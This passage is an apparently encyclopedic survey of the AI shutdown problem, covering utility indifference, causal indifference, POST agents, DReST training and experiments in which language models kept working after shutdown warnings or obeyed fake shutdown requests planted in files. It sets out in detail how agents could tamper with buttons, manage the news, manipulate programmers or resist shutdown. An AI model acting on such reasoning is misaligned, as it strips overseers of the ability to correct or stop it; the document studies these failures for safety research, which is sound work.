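The agent writes the software that ignores the button. More generally, by Theorem 6, if one first action is better than another by any amount ε according to U_N without a press, the agent prefers it, even if it is worse by an arbitrarily large δ according to U_S after a press. This follows directly from Theorem 4, since the agent's score for a first action is v_N, which does not depend on U_S.

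The same reasoning applies to the agent's own code. Arbital points out that an agent able to modify itself will not keep its shutdown function, because the expected compensation offsets the disaster that removing it would cause. Theorem 3 shows that an agent with utility U shuts down after a press, but the agent may no longer have utility U by then.

Soares and colleagues think this fault is hard to repair because two of their requirements conflict. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the button is pressed cannot also make any effort to preserve its shutdown behaviour. They don't think the agent should be told to preserve that behaviour above all else either, since it might then use valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down.

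### Managing the news

Theorem 4 rules out tampering that lowers v_N, but not tampering that raises it. Because v_N is conditional on no press, the agent can raise it by choosing when presses happen.

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. The agent can just watch, or it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

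| | Chance of heads, given no press | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | ½ | 5 |
| Build the arm | 1 | 10 |

With the arm in place, the button stays up only if the coin lands heads, so v_N is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives compensation of 10. The agent therefore expects 10 either way, and it builds the arm.

The result that connected effective disbelief with modified rewards required an event that the agent could not influence. The coin example shows what happens when the agent can influence the event. The value v_N is the sum of probability times normal utility over all histories without a press, divided by the probability of no press. The arm does not change the sum, because the histories it removes had zero utility, but it halves the probability of no press, so v_N doubles.

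The method also works for much longer odds. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, and a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000. With a device that presses the button whenever the ticket loses, buying the ticket scores 1,009. The agent will also remove any mechanism that would press the button after good news. If it expects its programmers to shut it down when something very good happens according to U_N, it has a reason to change how they react. An agent that can't reach the button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever an outcome is worse than expected, so that the programmers press the button for it.

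Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which values an act by what it indicates about the world. David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Giving the press some weight doesn't help as long as the agent still conditions on it. Arbital considers an agent that maximises

0.75 · E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | press; a]

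with these weights fixed, however likely a press really is. The agent then has no reason to make a press more or less likely as such. But suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, which is very bad according to U_N. If the agent commits itself to pressing the button exactly when the asteroid strikes, there is no strike in any history without a press. It behaves as if this commitment had reduced the chance of a strike from 99 to 25 per cent. Arbital calls such a button an "outcome pump", and warns that the fixed weights could disrupt Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency.

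Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the weights to match the true probabilities given the action the agent chooses. In the asteroid example, there may be no such action. If the weight of a press is 10 per cent, the agent plans to press the button when the asteroid strikes, which makes the true probability of a press 99 per cent. If the weight is changed to 99 per cent, the agent would rather press when the asteroid misses, which makes the true probability 1 per cent. With a weight of 1 per cent, the agent returns to its original plan.

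### Setting the button instead of conditioning on it

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. The usual tool for this is computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator. When the agent conditions on "no press", it keeps only the histories without a press, which also changes its beliefs about what might have caused a press. To evaluate do(no press), the agent instead sets the button to "up" in its causal model and leaves all earlier causes unchanged.

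With the arm in place, conditioning on "no press" implies that the coin landed heads. Under do(no press), the coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm still pushes the button, but the button stays up anyway. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent won't build it if the work of building reduces its utility at all.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give two general methods for making an agent's reward depend on an event X without giving the agent a reason to influence X. Both replace X with unriggable events, whose probability no policy can change.

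In the policy counterfactual, the designer chooses a default policy, and the reward depends on whether X *would have happened* if the agent had always followed it. The probability of this event Y, given a history h, is

P(Y | h) = Σ P(initial state s | h) · P(X | s, default policy)

where the sum runs over the initial states. The agent's actions can teach it about the initial state but can't change it, so Y is unriggable (their Theorem 7).

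At the concert venue, the default policy could be to ask every guest for an identity card. Under that policy, the guests with wristbands would be the adults. If the robot's reward for serving a drink depends on whether the guest would have a wristband under the default policy, instead of on whether they actually have one, the robot gains nothing by handing wristbands to teenagers. It gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. The default policy doesn't need to be good; this one has an expected reward of −1 per guest.

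The policy counterfactual suits a wristband better than a shutdown button. If the default policy were to do nothing, the agent would shut down only if its programmers would have pressed the button on an idle machine. Pressing it in response to something the agent actually did would have no effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the method is no use when people need to control the agent through X in the real world.

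*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a simple version of causal counterfactual indifference, which keeps the real button. Before anyone can press the button, a hidden mechanism either jams it so that nothing can push it down (with a tiny probability ε), pushes it down itself (also with probability ε), or leaves it to work normally. The agent sees whether the button went down but not what the mechanism did. Its utility is q · U_N if the mechanism jammed the button, (1 − q) · U_S if the mechanism pushed it, and zero otherwise.

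The agent has no reason to tamper with the button, because tampering makes no difference in the two cases where its utility isn't zero. If it sees a press, it knows the button wasn't jammed. The only nonzero case left is the one where the mechanism pushed the button, so it maximises U_S. If it sees no press, it maximises U_N for the corresponding reason.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's general version needs two unriggable events, Y₁ for "press" and Y₀ for "no press". At every point, the probability of Y₁ must not exceed the lowest probability of a press under any policy, and the probability of Y₀ must not exceed the lowest probability of no press. At least one of the events must always have positive probability, and each must be independent of the reward it controls. Then, once a press is certain whatever the agent does, Y₀ has probability zero and the agent maximises the reward for a press (Theorem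 11). At the concert venue, humans already check one guest in a hundred at random, so no artificial mechanism is needed. The robot gains 1 for serving a checked guest who is an adult, loses 1 for serving a checked guest who isn't, and gets nothing for serving an unchecked guest.

Taylor's agent meets every condition for consistency. It has a fixed utility function and undistorted probabilities, it conditionalises, and both of the cases it cares about have positive probability. Only its utilities are unusual, because they are zero in almost every situation it will face.

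### Causal indifference

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study the same idea without the die. Their causally indifferent agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Unlike the compensated agent, this agent prepares for the button to be pressed. In the construction project, software that obeys the button scores 9.999 + 0 and software that ignores it scores 10 − 1,000, so the agent writes the software that obeys.

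Carey and Everitt ask when such an agent is "shutdown instructable", which requires three things:

- The agent is obedient. It shuts down, along with any agents it has built, whenever the human asks it to.
- The human is vigilant, which means that they ask for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected utility for them than shutting it down.
- The agent is cautious, which means that shutting it down never has a negative expected utility for the human. Otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

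They prove that an agent with all three properties benefits the human on average. They then let U_S be a penalty of k for failing to shut down and show that, for a suitable k, causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable agent under two conditions. For every sufficiently large k, the policies that maximise the sum must keep the human vigilant and the agent cautious, and at least one obedient policy must exist. The proof relies on k being large enough that no gain in the other branch outweighs the penalty.

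The method with the compensating term, called utility indifference, needs stronger conditions. Obedience must still be possible after *every* first action that is best for U_N given no press. This condition fails if one of those actions builds machinery that ignores the button. Under every policy, the human must also have a positive probability of giving each instruction, and shutting down must be harmless. Even then, the agent is only guaranteed to obey requests that can occur under its own policy. With causal indifference, it would also obey a request that someone imposed from outside.

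The weak point in both results is the assumption about vigilance. An agent that doesn't care whether someone presses the button has no motive to deceive its programmers, but Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference doesn't give it an incentive to keep them properly informed either. Programmers who never hear about a fault won't press the button because of it. Carey and Everitt's alternative requires the agent's choices to satisfy constraints of obedience, vigilance and caution, but defining vigilance and caution takes the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function would need a button much less.

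A large k also makes the agent willing to sacrifice almost any amount of normal utility to make sure it can shut down, which is the wasteful checking that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single sum with several utility functions ranked lexicographically. The ordinary task ranks last, so it matters only when the safety-related utilities are tied. The paper also argues that being corrigible and benefiting the human are logically independent in general, so an agent can respond properly to its button and still do net harm, or do good while ignoring it.

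### Weights that ignore the evidence

Causal indifference gives the two branches equal weight. Evidence can change the expected utilities within each branch but not the weights, because the agent evaluates both branches by intervening on the button and never multiplies by the probability of a press.

Suppose the agent can take a precaution that lowers its utility by 1 if the button is not pressed and raises it by 3 if it is. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser takes the precaution if the probability of a press is above 25 per cent.

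| Probability of a press | Ordinary expected gain | Compensated agent | Causally indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.96 | −1, refuses | +1, accepts |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1, refuses | +1, accepts |
| 0.99 | +2.96 | −1, refuses | +1, accepts |

The compensated agent counts only the loss from taking the precaution, so it refuses even when a press is almost certain. The causally indifferent agent averages −1 and 3, so it accepts even when a press is very unlikely. Each agent chooses correctly in some cases, but neither's choice depends on the probability of a press.

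A designer could pick different weights. In Taylor's version, q is the weight on the button not being pressed, and a q close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. If the designer expects a press about once in a hundred runs and sets q to 0.99, the agent correctly refuses the precaution, but it also refuses when a programmer is already reaching for the button.

The agent still follows its plans despite this insensitivity. In the earlier example, a programmer's approach raised the probability of a press from 20 to 69 per cent. The causally indifferent agent reports the same change, but its weights stay equal. They were already equal when it planned for a programmer approaching, because forcing the button up or down doesn't affect who was walking towards it beforehand. The ratio of the weights is therefore the same before and after the signal, so the agent acts as planned. In terms of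 Taylor's die, it has conditionalised correctly, since an approaching programmer is no evidence about what the hidden mechanism did. But if we treat the weights as its probabilities for a press, it has failed to respond to strong evidence.

Because the agent ignores the connection between people pushing the button and the button going down, it will accept bets that no sensible agent would. Suppose the programmers push the button half the time, and it goes down whenever they push it. The agent is offered a bet that gains 2 if they push and the button stays up, and loses 1 if they push and it goes down. In the "no press" branch, where the button stays up, the agent expects to gain 0.5 × 2 = 1. In the "press" branch, where it goes down, the agent expects to lose 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The average of the two branches is +0.25, so the agent accepts, although it cannot win the bet and will lose 0.5 on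 average.

Taylor's other, more worrying problem is that the agent has a reason to prevent the programmers from resisting after a failed button press, perhaps by manipulating them psychologically. If they push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. A press almost never fails, but the agent gives great weight to the case in which the button is jammed. Telling the programmers not to resist would be a brittle and unrealistic solution. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring most of the actual probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how people's intentions relate to the button.

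*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) assigns the two terms of the sum to separate subagents inside one AI system. One maximises U_N under do(no press), and the other maximises U_S under do(press). The system takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action. Each subagent acts as if its own branch were certain to occur, so each is willing to give the other full control in the other branch. The subagent for U_S would veto machinery that ignores the button if that machinery is worse for U_S than the default action.

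Under this arrangement, the precaution would go ahead only if the subagent for U_N got something in return, because that subagent would lose 1 from the precaution and gain nothing. Replying in the discussion of the proposal, one participant acknowledges that the whole system would then act on a probability that mostly reflects the subagents' bargaining power. Another participant worries that the subagent for U_S would veto any long-term investment, because it expects the shutdown to come before the returns do. The reply is that U_S needn't count the cost of the investment. The proposal also gives the system no reason to keep the button working.

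### When the agent is exactly indifferent

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that indifference is brittle. The paper examines what happens if programmers make a mistake in AI systems that learn what a human wants. In one example, the system's reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error, and half of these errors lead to a loss of 50. This possibility contributes −2.5 to the expected value of running the system, more than its gains elsewhere can offset. If the human can reliably shut the system down, running it can be worth 0.9 on average.

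Suppose that the system's compensation for being shut down equals the utility it would expect once it reaches the point where the human can press the button. It can also take a route that avoids this point. If the detour lowers its expected utility by a trivial amount, it stays on the main route and the human can stop it. If the detour raises it trivially, for instance because the system can use the button's parts for something else, it takes the detour, and the system is then not worth running whatever instructions the human gives. Whether the button works therefore depends on the sign of a negligible difference in expected utility. By Theorem 4, the agent in the three-step model will likewise dismantle its button for parts if this raises v_N at all.

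The designer could instead base the compensation on what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown, and keep the system exactly indifferent. But then its choice is often undefined, because several actions are equally good. Carey considers having the system defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. It would be indifferent whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, so it would have to defer in all those situations, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

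Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, breaks the tie with a small bonus. The agent can refuse any shutdown or change to its goal without penalty. Its reward for an action is the action's expected value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent refused, plus a bonus δ if it actually accepts. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its future.

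In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request, but it can first make a detour to disable such requests. Suppose that, if it refuses all requests, going directly is worth 10 and making the detour is worth 9. With δ = 0.1, going directly and accepting requests scores 10.1, going directly and refusing them scores 10, and making the detour and accepting them scores 9.1. So the agent goes directly and shuts down if asked. Hudson reports that the method worked in small grid worlds of this kind, and that a version of it in language models' prompts made the models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down.

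According to Hudson, this construction meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements except the one about successors, which needs an extension. It also replaces exact indifference with a strict preference for accepting requests. But the bonus only affects whether the agent accepts a request that reaches it. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking requests when this doesn't reduce the agent's expected utility, so interfering with the channel must always reduce it at least a little. If the agent could gain by using the button's parts, both the original goal and the transformed one would still favour taking the button apart.

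## Agents that ignore how likely an early shutdown is

Carey's compensated agent either left its shutdown button alone or avoided it, depending on a negligible difference in expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems showing that a much wider class of agents has this weakness, including many that don't maximise expected utility. As a remedy, he proposes an agent that has no preference between early and late shutdown.

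### Three theorems about tampering

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in an agent's run, and a lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what follows when the button is not pressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what follows a press.

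The theorem has six conditions. The agent's ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer (Option Set Independence), and its rankings are transitive. It thinks at least one step ahead. It prefers a higher chance of the lottery it likes better. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it is also indifferent to shifts of probability between them. All else equal, it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

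Such an agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference about the press. The second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between two lotteries, anything better than one is also better than the other, so improving just one of them ends the indifference. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short or long run, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them.

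The third theorem concerns what the agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and considers a second step without discoveries no better or worse than being shut down. It then prefers 0 facts followed by 101 to 50 facts followed by shutdown, so it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown later.

More generally, suppose the agent would give up e units of utility now for some larger gain later, and would refuse e extra units now if the later loss were large enough. If a run that continues is at least as good as one that stops, then continuing with the larger gain is better than stopping, even after giving up e, so the agent will give up e to prevent a press. If stopping is at least as good as continuing, then it is better than continuing with the extra e and the large loss, so the agent will forgo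 e to cause a press. Completeness guarantees that at least one of these conditions holds. A more patient agent will give up more utility, which is a problem because patience also makes agents useful.

To be sure that an agent won't tamper, a designer has to make it violate at least one of the conditions. Training the agent to dislike tampering would do this, but Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike covers methods the trainers never thought of, or that it would outweigh an unusually large gain. He classifies Armstrong's compensating term as a violation of Option Set Independence. Thornley himself proposes dropping completeness.

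### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A POST agent has many preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs that end at different times.

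People have gaps in their preferences too. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single utility scale can represent this, because both kinds of mint would need the same utility as pistachio but different utilities from each other. Enough raisins in the mint would eventually give a person a preference, but no improvement to a long run, however large, makes a POST agent prefer it to a short one.

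Thornley argues that agents in the real world choose between lotteries, and that resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every run length. He is replying to the suggestion that this agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. His argument relies on conditionalisation. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, Bayes' rule could never raise that probability, whatever the agent observed, and the agent would bet against that length at any odds. A competent agent therefore gives every length a positive probability. Lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths are called same-length lotteries, even if one makes a long run far more likely.

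POST itself is silent about lotteries, so the argument needs more conditions. The first step is to show that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries share no lengths, this follows from the condition that an agent preferring one lottery to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Partial overlap is harder. Suppose three states are equally likely, and each of these gambles gives a short or long run of the stated value:

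| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

A is better than B in two states, and in the third the agent has no preference because the lengths differ. B has the same advantage over C, and so on down to F, which has the same advantage over A. If this advantage were enough for a preference, the agent's preferences would be circular. Similar circles exist however large a majority of states is required for a preference. Thornley assumes that an agent with any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries would have them in such clear cases, and concludes that an agent without circular preferences has no preferences between such lotteries.

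The next condition is that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability from one option to another if it has no preference between them. If a shop picks your ice cream flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the assistant to make one more likely.

These conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Suppose X and Y are same-length lotteries, and the agent considers X at least as good as Y given each possible length and better given at least one. Then it always chooses X, whatever probabilities X and Y assign to the lengths.

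### Paying 1 for a better chance of a long run

Suppose a short run is worth 4 to the agent and a long run is worth 10. If the agent does nothing, each has a probability of 0.5. It can give up 1 unit of value to raise the probability of a long run to 0.9.

| | Given a short run | Given a long run | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Pay 1 | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An expected-utility maximiser pays, and would do so at any price up to 2.4. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Paying leaves it with 3 instead of 4 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long run, so it refuses, and would refuse even if the price were 0.01.

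Ignoring the chance of an early shutdown looks like a mistake. Thorstad compares it to arguing that you shouldn't pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. That argument overlooks that paying keeps you out of jail. Thornley answers a similar case by pointing out that such reasoning fails only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, as the taxpayer prefers freedom to jail. The POST agent has no preference for a long run, so it neglects nothing it wants. But the user, who bears the loss, may well want a long run.

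Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones. Suppose the agent can earn 1 now, or earn nothing now and 3 later if it is still running. For these cases Thornley derives a stronger theorem, Neutrality+. Let Xᵢ be what lottery X yields given a run of length i, and let uᵢ be the agent's expected utility for lotteries over runs of that length. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y whenever

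Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ)

An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the option, but the neutral agent leaves these probabilities out. In the example, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the neutral agent invests.

The theorem assumes the usual axioms of expected utility within each length, transitivity, and a weak form of independence. It also needs a common scale for comparing a unit of utility in a short run with one in a long run. The designer sets this scale by training the agent to be indifferent between two particular even-chance gambles, one with an extra unit in the short run and the other with an extra unit in the long run. The proof then shifts small amounts of utility between lengths, keeping the agent indifferent, until one option is better for every length and Neutrality applies.

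Halving the scale for short runs makes the agent act as though those runs were half as likely. The designer can therefore choose scales that make the agent act on any fixed probabilities for the run lengths, much as multiplying the utilities in an event changed that event's effective probability.

### Evidence about shutdown

The agent updates its beliefs by conditionalising. If a programmer walks towards the button, the agent correctly raises its probability of an early shutdown. But this probability isn't in the sum, so the change doesn't affect the agent's choices, just as it didn't affect the causally indifferent agent's weights.

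Evidence about what a run of a given length would contain does affect the agent's choices, and can lead it to resist shutdown. Suppose allowing shutdown is worth 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting is worth 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one. The 10 is high because an agent that resisted and survived would have learned that it was powerful enough to achieve a great deal. Neutrality then no longer favours allowing shutdown, and with equal scales Neutrality+ favours resisting, by 10 to 4.

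Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the agent prefers a feeble attempt to a serious one with a 90 per cent chance of success, because the feeble attempt is worth 11 in a long run, even though it raises the probability of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects most agents to be less certain about what humans will allow than about their own power, so surviving without resisting would be the better news. This second reply is an empirical guess and could fail for an agent that knows its overseers well.

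### Plans that change with the news

Neutral agents violate the independence axiom, and Thornley gives an example that can be written directly as a decision tree. A coin lands heads or tails. On heads, the agent gets a long run worth 1. On tails, it can leave the button alone, which gives an 80 per cent chance of a short run worth 1 and a 20 per cent chance of a long run worth 6. It can instead obstruct the button, which swaps these chances but reduces the value of the long run to 5.

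| | Given a short run | Given a long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to leave the button alone | 1 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Plan to obstruct it | 1 | 2.78 | 3.78 |
| After tails, leave it alone | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| After tails, obstruct it | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The agent plans to obstruct the button if the coin lands tails, but when it does land tails, the agent leaves the button alone. At the planning stage, a long run might follow either heads or tails. Obstruction raises the share that follow tails from ⅙ to 4/9, and because those long runs are more valuable, the average value of a long run rises. After the coin lands tails, every long run follows tails, so obstruction can't raise the average and only reduces value. The agent has updated its beliefs correctly and ignored the heads branch, which is now closed, but its decision weights have shifted.

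The agent keeps its plans when news only rules out some run lengths. If it learns that it has survived the third step, the terms for shorter runs drop out of the sum and the others don't change, so it ranks the remaining options as before. It abandons plans only when the news changes how likely the remaining lengths are relative to one another.

In the coin example, the change of plan is safe because the agent ends up leaving the button alone. The danger is that the agent will bind itself beforehand, for instance by building a robot that obstructs the button after tails. It would give up to 0.47 in runs of both lengths to do so. Compensated agents had the same motive to manage the news. With two lengths, Neutrality+ has the same form as the fixed-weight formula that Arbital criticised.

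Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but expects it to be minor. Building the robot takes resources, and in his version of the example a cost of $1 is enough to deter the agent. The agent also chooses the cheapest method even if it makes immediate shutdown almost certain. For example, it would choose an obvious way to build the robot over a secret one to save 50 cents, even though this raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The argument depends on cheap methods being easy to notice, which seems plausible for robots but less so for a few lines of code.

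### Exploiting incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent has a long run worth 3. Someone offers to exchange it for a short run worth 5, and then to exchange that for a long run worth 2. The agent has no preference in either exchange, so it chooses at random. If it accepts each offer half the time, it has a 25 per cent chance of ending up with the long run worth 2, when it could have kept the one worth 3.

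Several writers, including the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, have argued that a capable agent will notice this risk and complete its preferences to avoid it. The agent would then have preferences about length again, so by the first theorem it would have a reason to tamper.

Thornley replies that the agent can keep its gaps by making a plan and sticking to it, which is known as resolute choice. After giving up the run worth 3, it would refuse the run worth 2. Critics such as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson consider this irrational because it makes a preference depend on the past, which violates what is here called tree consequentialism. Thornley answers that for an engineer it only matters whether an agent can behave this way, and that it obviously can.

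He could also reply that, by his own argument, a competent agent only ever chooses between same-length lotteries, and Neutrality+ ranks all of those. The gaps in the ranking appear in training, where the agent chooses between definite lengths, and the exchanges above can't be arranged once the agent is deployed.

But the agent still violates independence, which exposes it to a different kind of exploitation. Thornley concedes this, and replies that agents will find it difficult to modify their own preferences and will have to give something up to do so. Resolute choice would be a dangerous remedy, because an agent that always stuck to its plans would obstruct the button after tails, as it had planned, without needing a robot. Thornley's case for safety requires the agent to reconsider at that point, so a designer would have to train it to be resolute about exchanges between lengths without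 making it resolute in general.

### Training agents to choose at random

Ordinary reinforcement learning won't reliably produce POST. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some deterministic policy is optimal, and training may well produce it. Thornley and four co-authors (2025) therefore introduced a reward function called DReST, which gives less reward when an agent repeats a length it has already chosen. The agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths.

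Suppose an agent plays twice and loses a tenth of its second reward if both runs have the same length. If it chooses the long run with probability p each time, the chance of a repeat is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest when p is ½, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin each time.

According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used DReST to train deep reinforcement-learning agents in small grid worlds. The agents move one square at a time, collect coins, and can step on a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measure the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths the agent chooses, −Σ P(i) · log₂ P(i). With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for 90:10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a run of that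 length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

These scores support the claim that POST is trainable, at least in simple settings. They don't show whether an agent will refuse to give something up for a better chance of a long run. An agent with perfect neutrality still delays its shutdown half the time when it can choose the length directly, and the further conditions are supposed to make it reliably refuse that trade instead of choosing at random.

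Thorstad objects that DReST agents perform worse than ordinary agents. If an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one, a DReST agent with a perfect usefulness score averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent delays the shutdown and collects 2. If the long run offers 100 coins, the averages are 50.5 and 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

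A neutral agent can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2. It earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards, which has a 99 per cent chance if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. They can repeat this for every fault they find, provided the first theft isn't a disaster.

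### An agent that listens to the request

Thorstad argues that the first theorem leaves out the human's request. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to not eating it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

He gives two reasons. The first is that the request is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. The second is that an agent that cares about people's wishes will rank obstructing the button after a request below complying. Such an agent is not indifferent to tampering, so the first theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem still applies to an agent that only updates its beliefs, but it now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown.

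The following example shows what the argument from evidence requires. Suppose an agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that conditionalises and carries out its plans. For this agent, shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10 if it doesn't lead to a catastrophe. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it does, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. People request shutdown in 90 per cent of the cases that would end in catastrophe and in 1 per cent of the others. Before any request, continuing is worth about 9. A request raises the probability of catastrophe to about 8 per cent, which lowers the value of continuing to about −74, so the agent shuts down. Beforehand, it would give up as much as 0.8 units of utility to make sure that it could hear requests.

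If people also request shutdown in 20 per cent of the harmless cases, a request raises the probability of catastrophe to only 0.4 per cent. Continuing is still worth about 5, so the agent has a reason to resist. With these values, a request must be about ten times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise to remove that reason.

The agent must also share the human view of what counts as a catastrophe. If it cares only about paperclips, it learns from a request that a press is coming and has more reason to act quickly. Thornley wants a safeguard for this case, in which training has failed to give the agent the right goals. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of always doing what people want without being so unconcerned that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that anyone who expects such unconcern should argue for it. Neither has shown how likely such unconcern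 is, and the choice between their approaches depends largely on that.

Experiments with language models partly support both sides. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which three leading models kept solving maths problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs after a warning that the next problem would trigger a shutdown. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply.

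*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software and command-line tasks and let the models verify each request by its signature. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases on the three sets of tasks. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In recorded conversations with developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models gave finishing the task first as their reason.

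Most models therefore respond to a clear request most of the time, as Thorstad would expect. But none of these tasks involved a catastrophe, and Biyani and colleagues measured whether models stopped, not whether they would tamper with a button beforehand.

Their results also show that an agent that treats requests as evidence needs a reliable way to tell who sent them. Otherwise, anyone who can write to its files can switch it off. Without the signature check, failures on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32 and Qwen obeyed none.

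## Agents whose reward function is replaced while they run

Programmers who find a fault in an agent's goal may prefer to replace its reward function R with a better one, R′, while it runs, rather than shut it down. Suppose a software agent receives a reward of 1 for each function it writes today, and from tomorrow will receive 1 for each bug it fixes. If it judges tomorrow by today's reward function, it has a reason to block the change, because otherwise it will stop writing functions. If it instead tries to maximise its total reward over both days, it has a reason to fill today's code with bugs that it can fix tomorrow.

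### The wristband robot

The concert robot of Armstrong and O'Rourke prepares for a change of reward by giving everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. Its jobs at the door and the bar have separate rewards. The door reward deducts 1 each time the robot asks for an identity card and 1 each time it needs a human's correction. The bar reward adds 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and deducts 1 for serving a guest without one. Each reward works well alone. With only the door reward, the robot gives wristbands to guests who look adult, and with only the bar reward, it serves exactly the guests who have wristbands.

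The trouble starts when the robot maximises the sum. If it goes by appearance, it misjudges a third of the guests and humans catch one in a hundred of those mistakes, so it loses 1/300 per guest at the door. Half the guests end up with wristbands, which earns it ½ per guest at the bar:

½ − 1/300 = 149/300

If the robot gives everyone a wristband, humans correct it only when they happen to check one of the half who are under age, which is one guest in 200. It then loses 1 and can't sell that guest a drink. Every other guest earns it 1:

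199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

The robot nearly doubles its reward by ignoring what the guests look like.

### Cancelling the gain with a corrective reward

To remove this motive, the designer can switch the robot from the door reward R to the bar reward R′ and add a single corrective reward just after the switch:

C(h) = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π, h)

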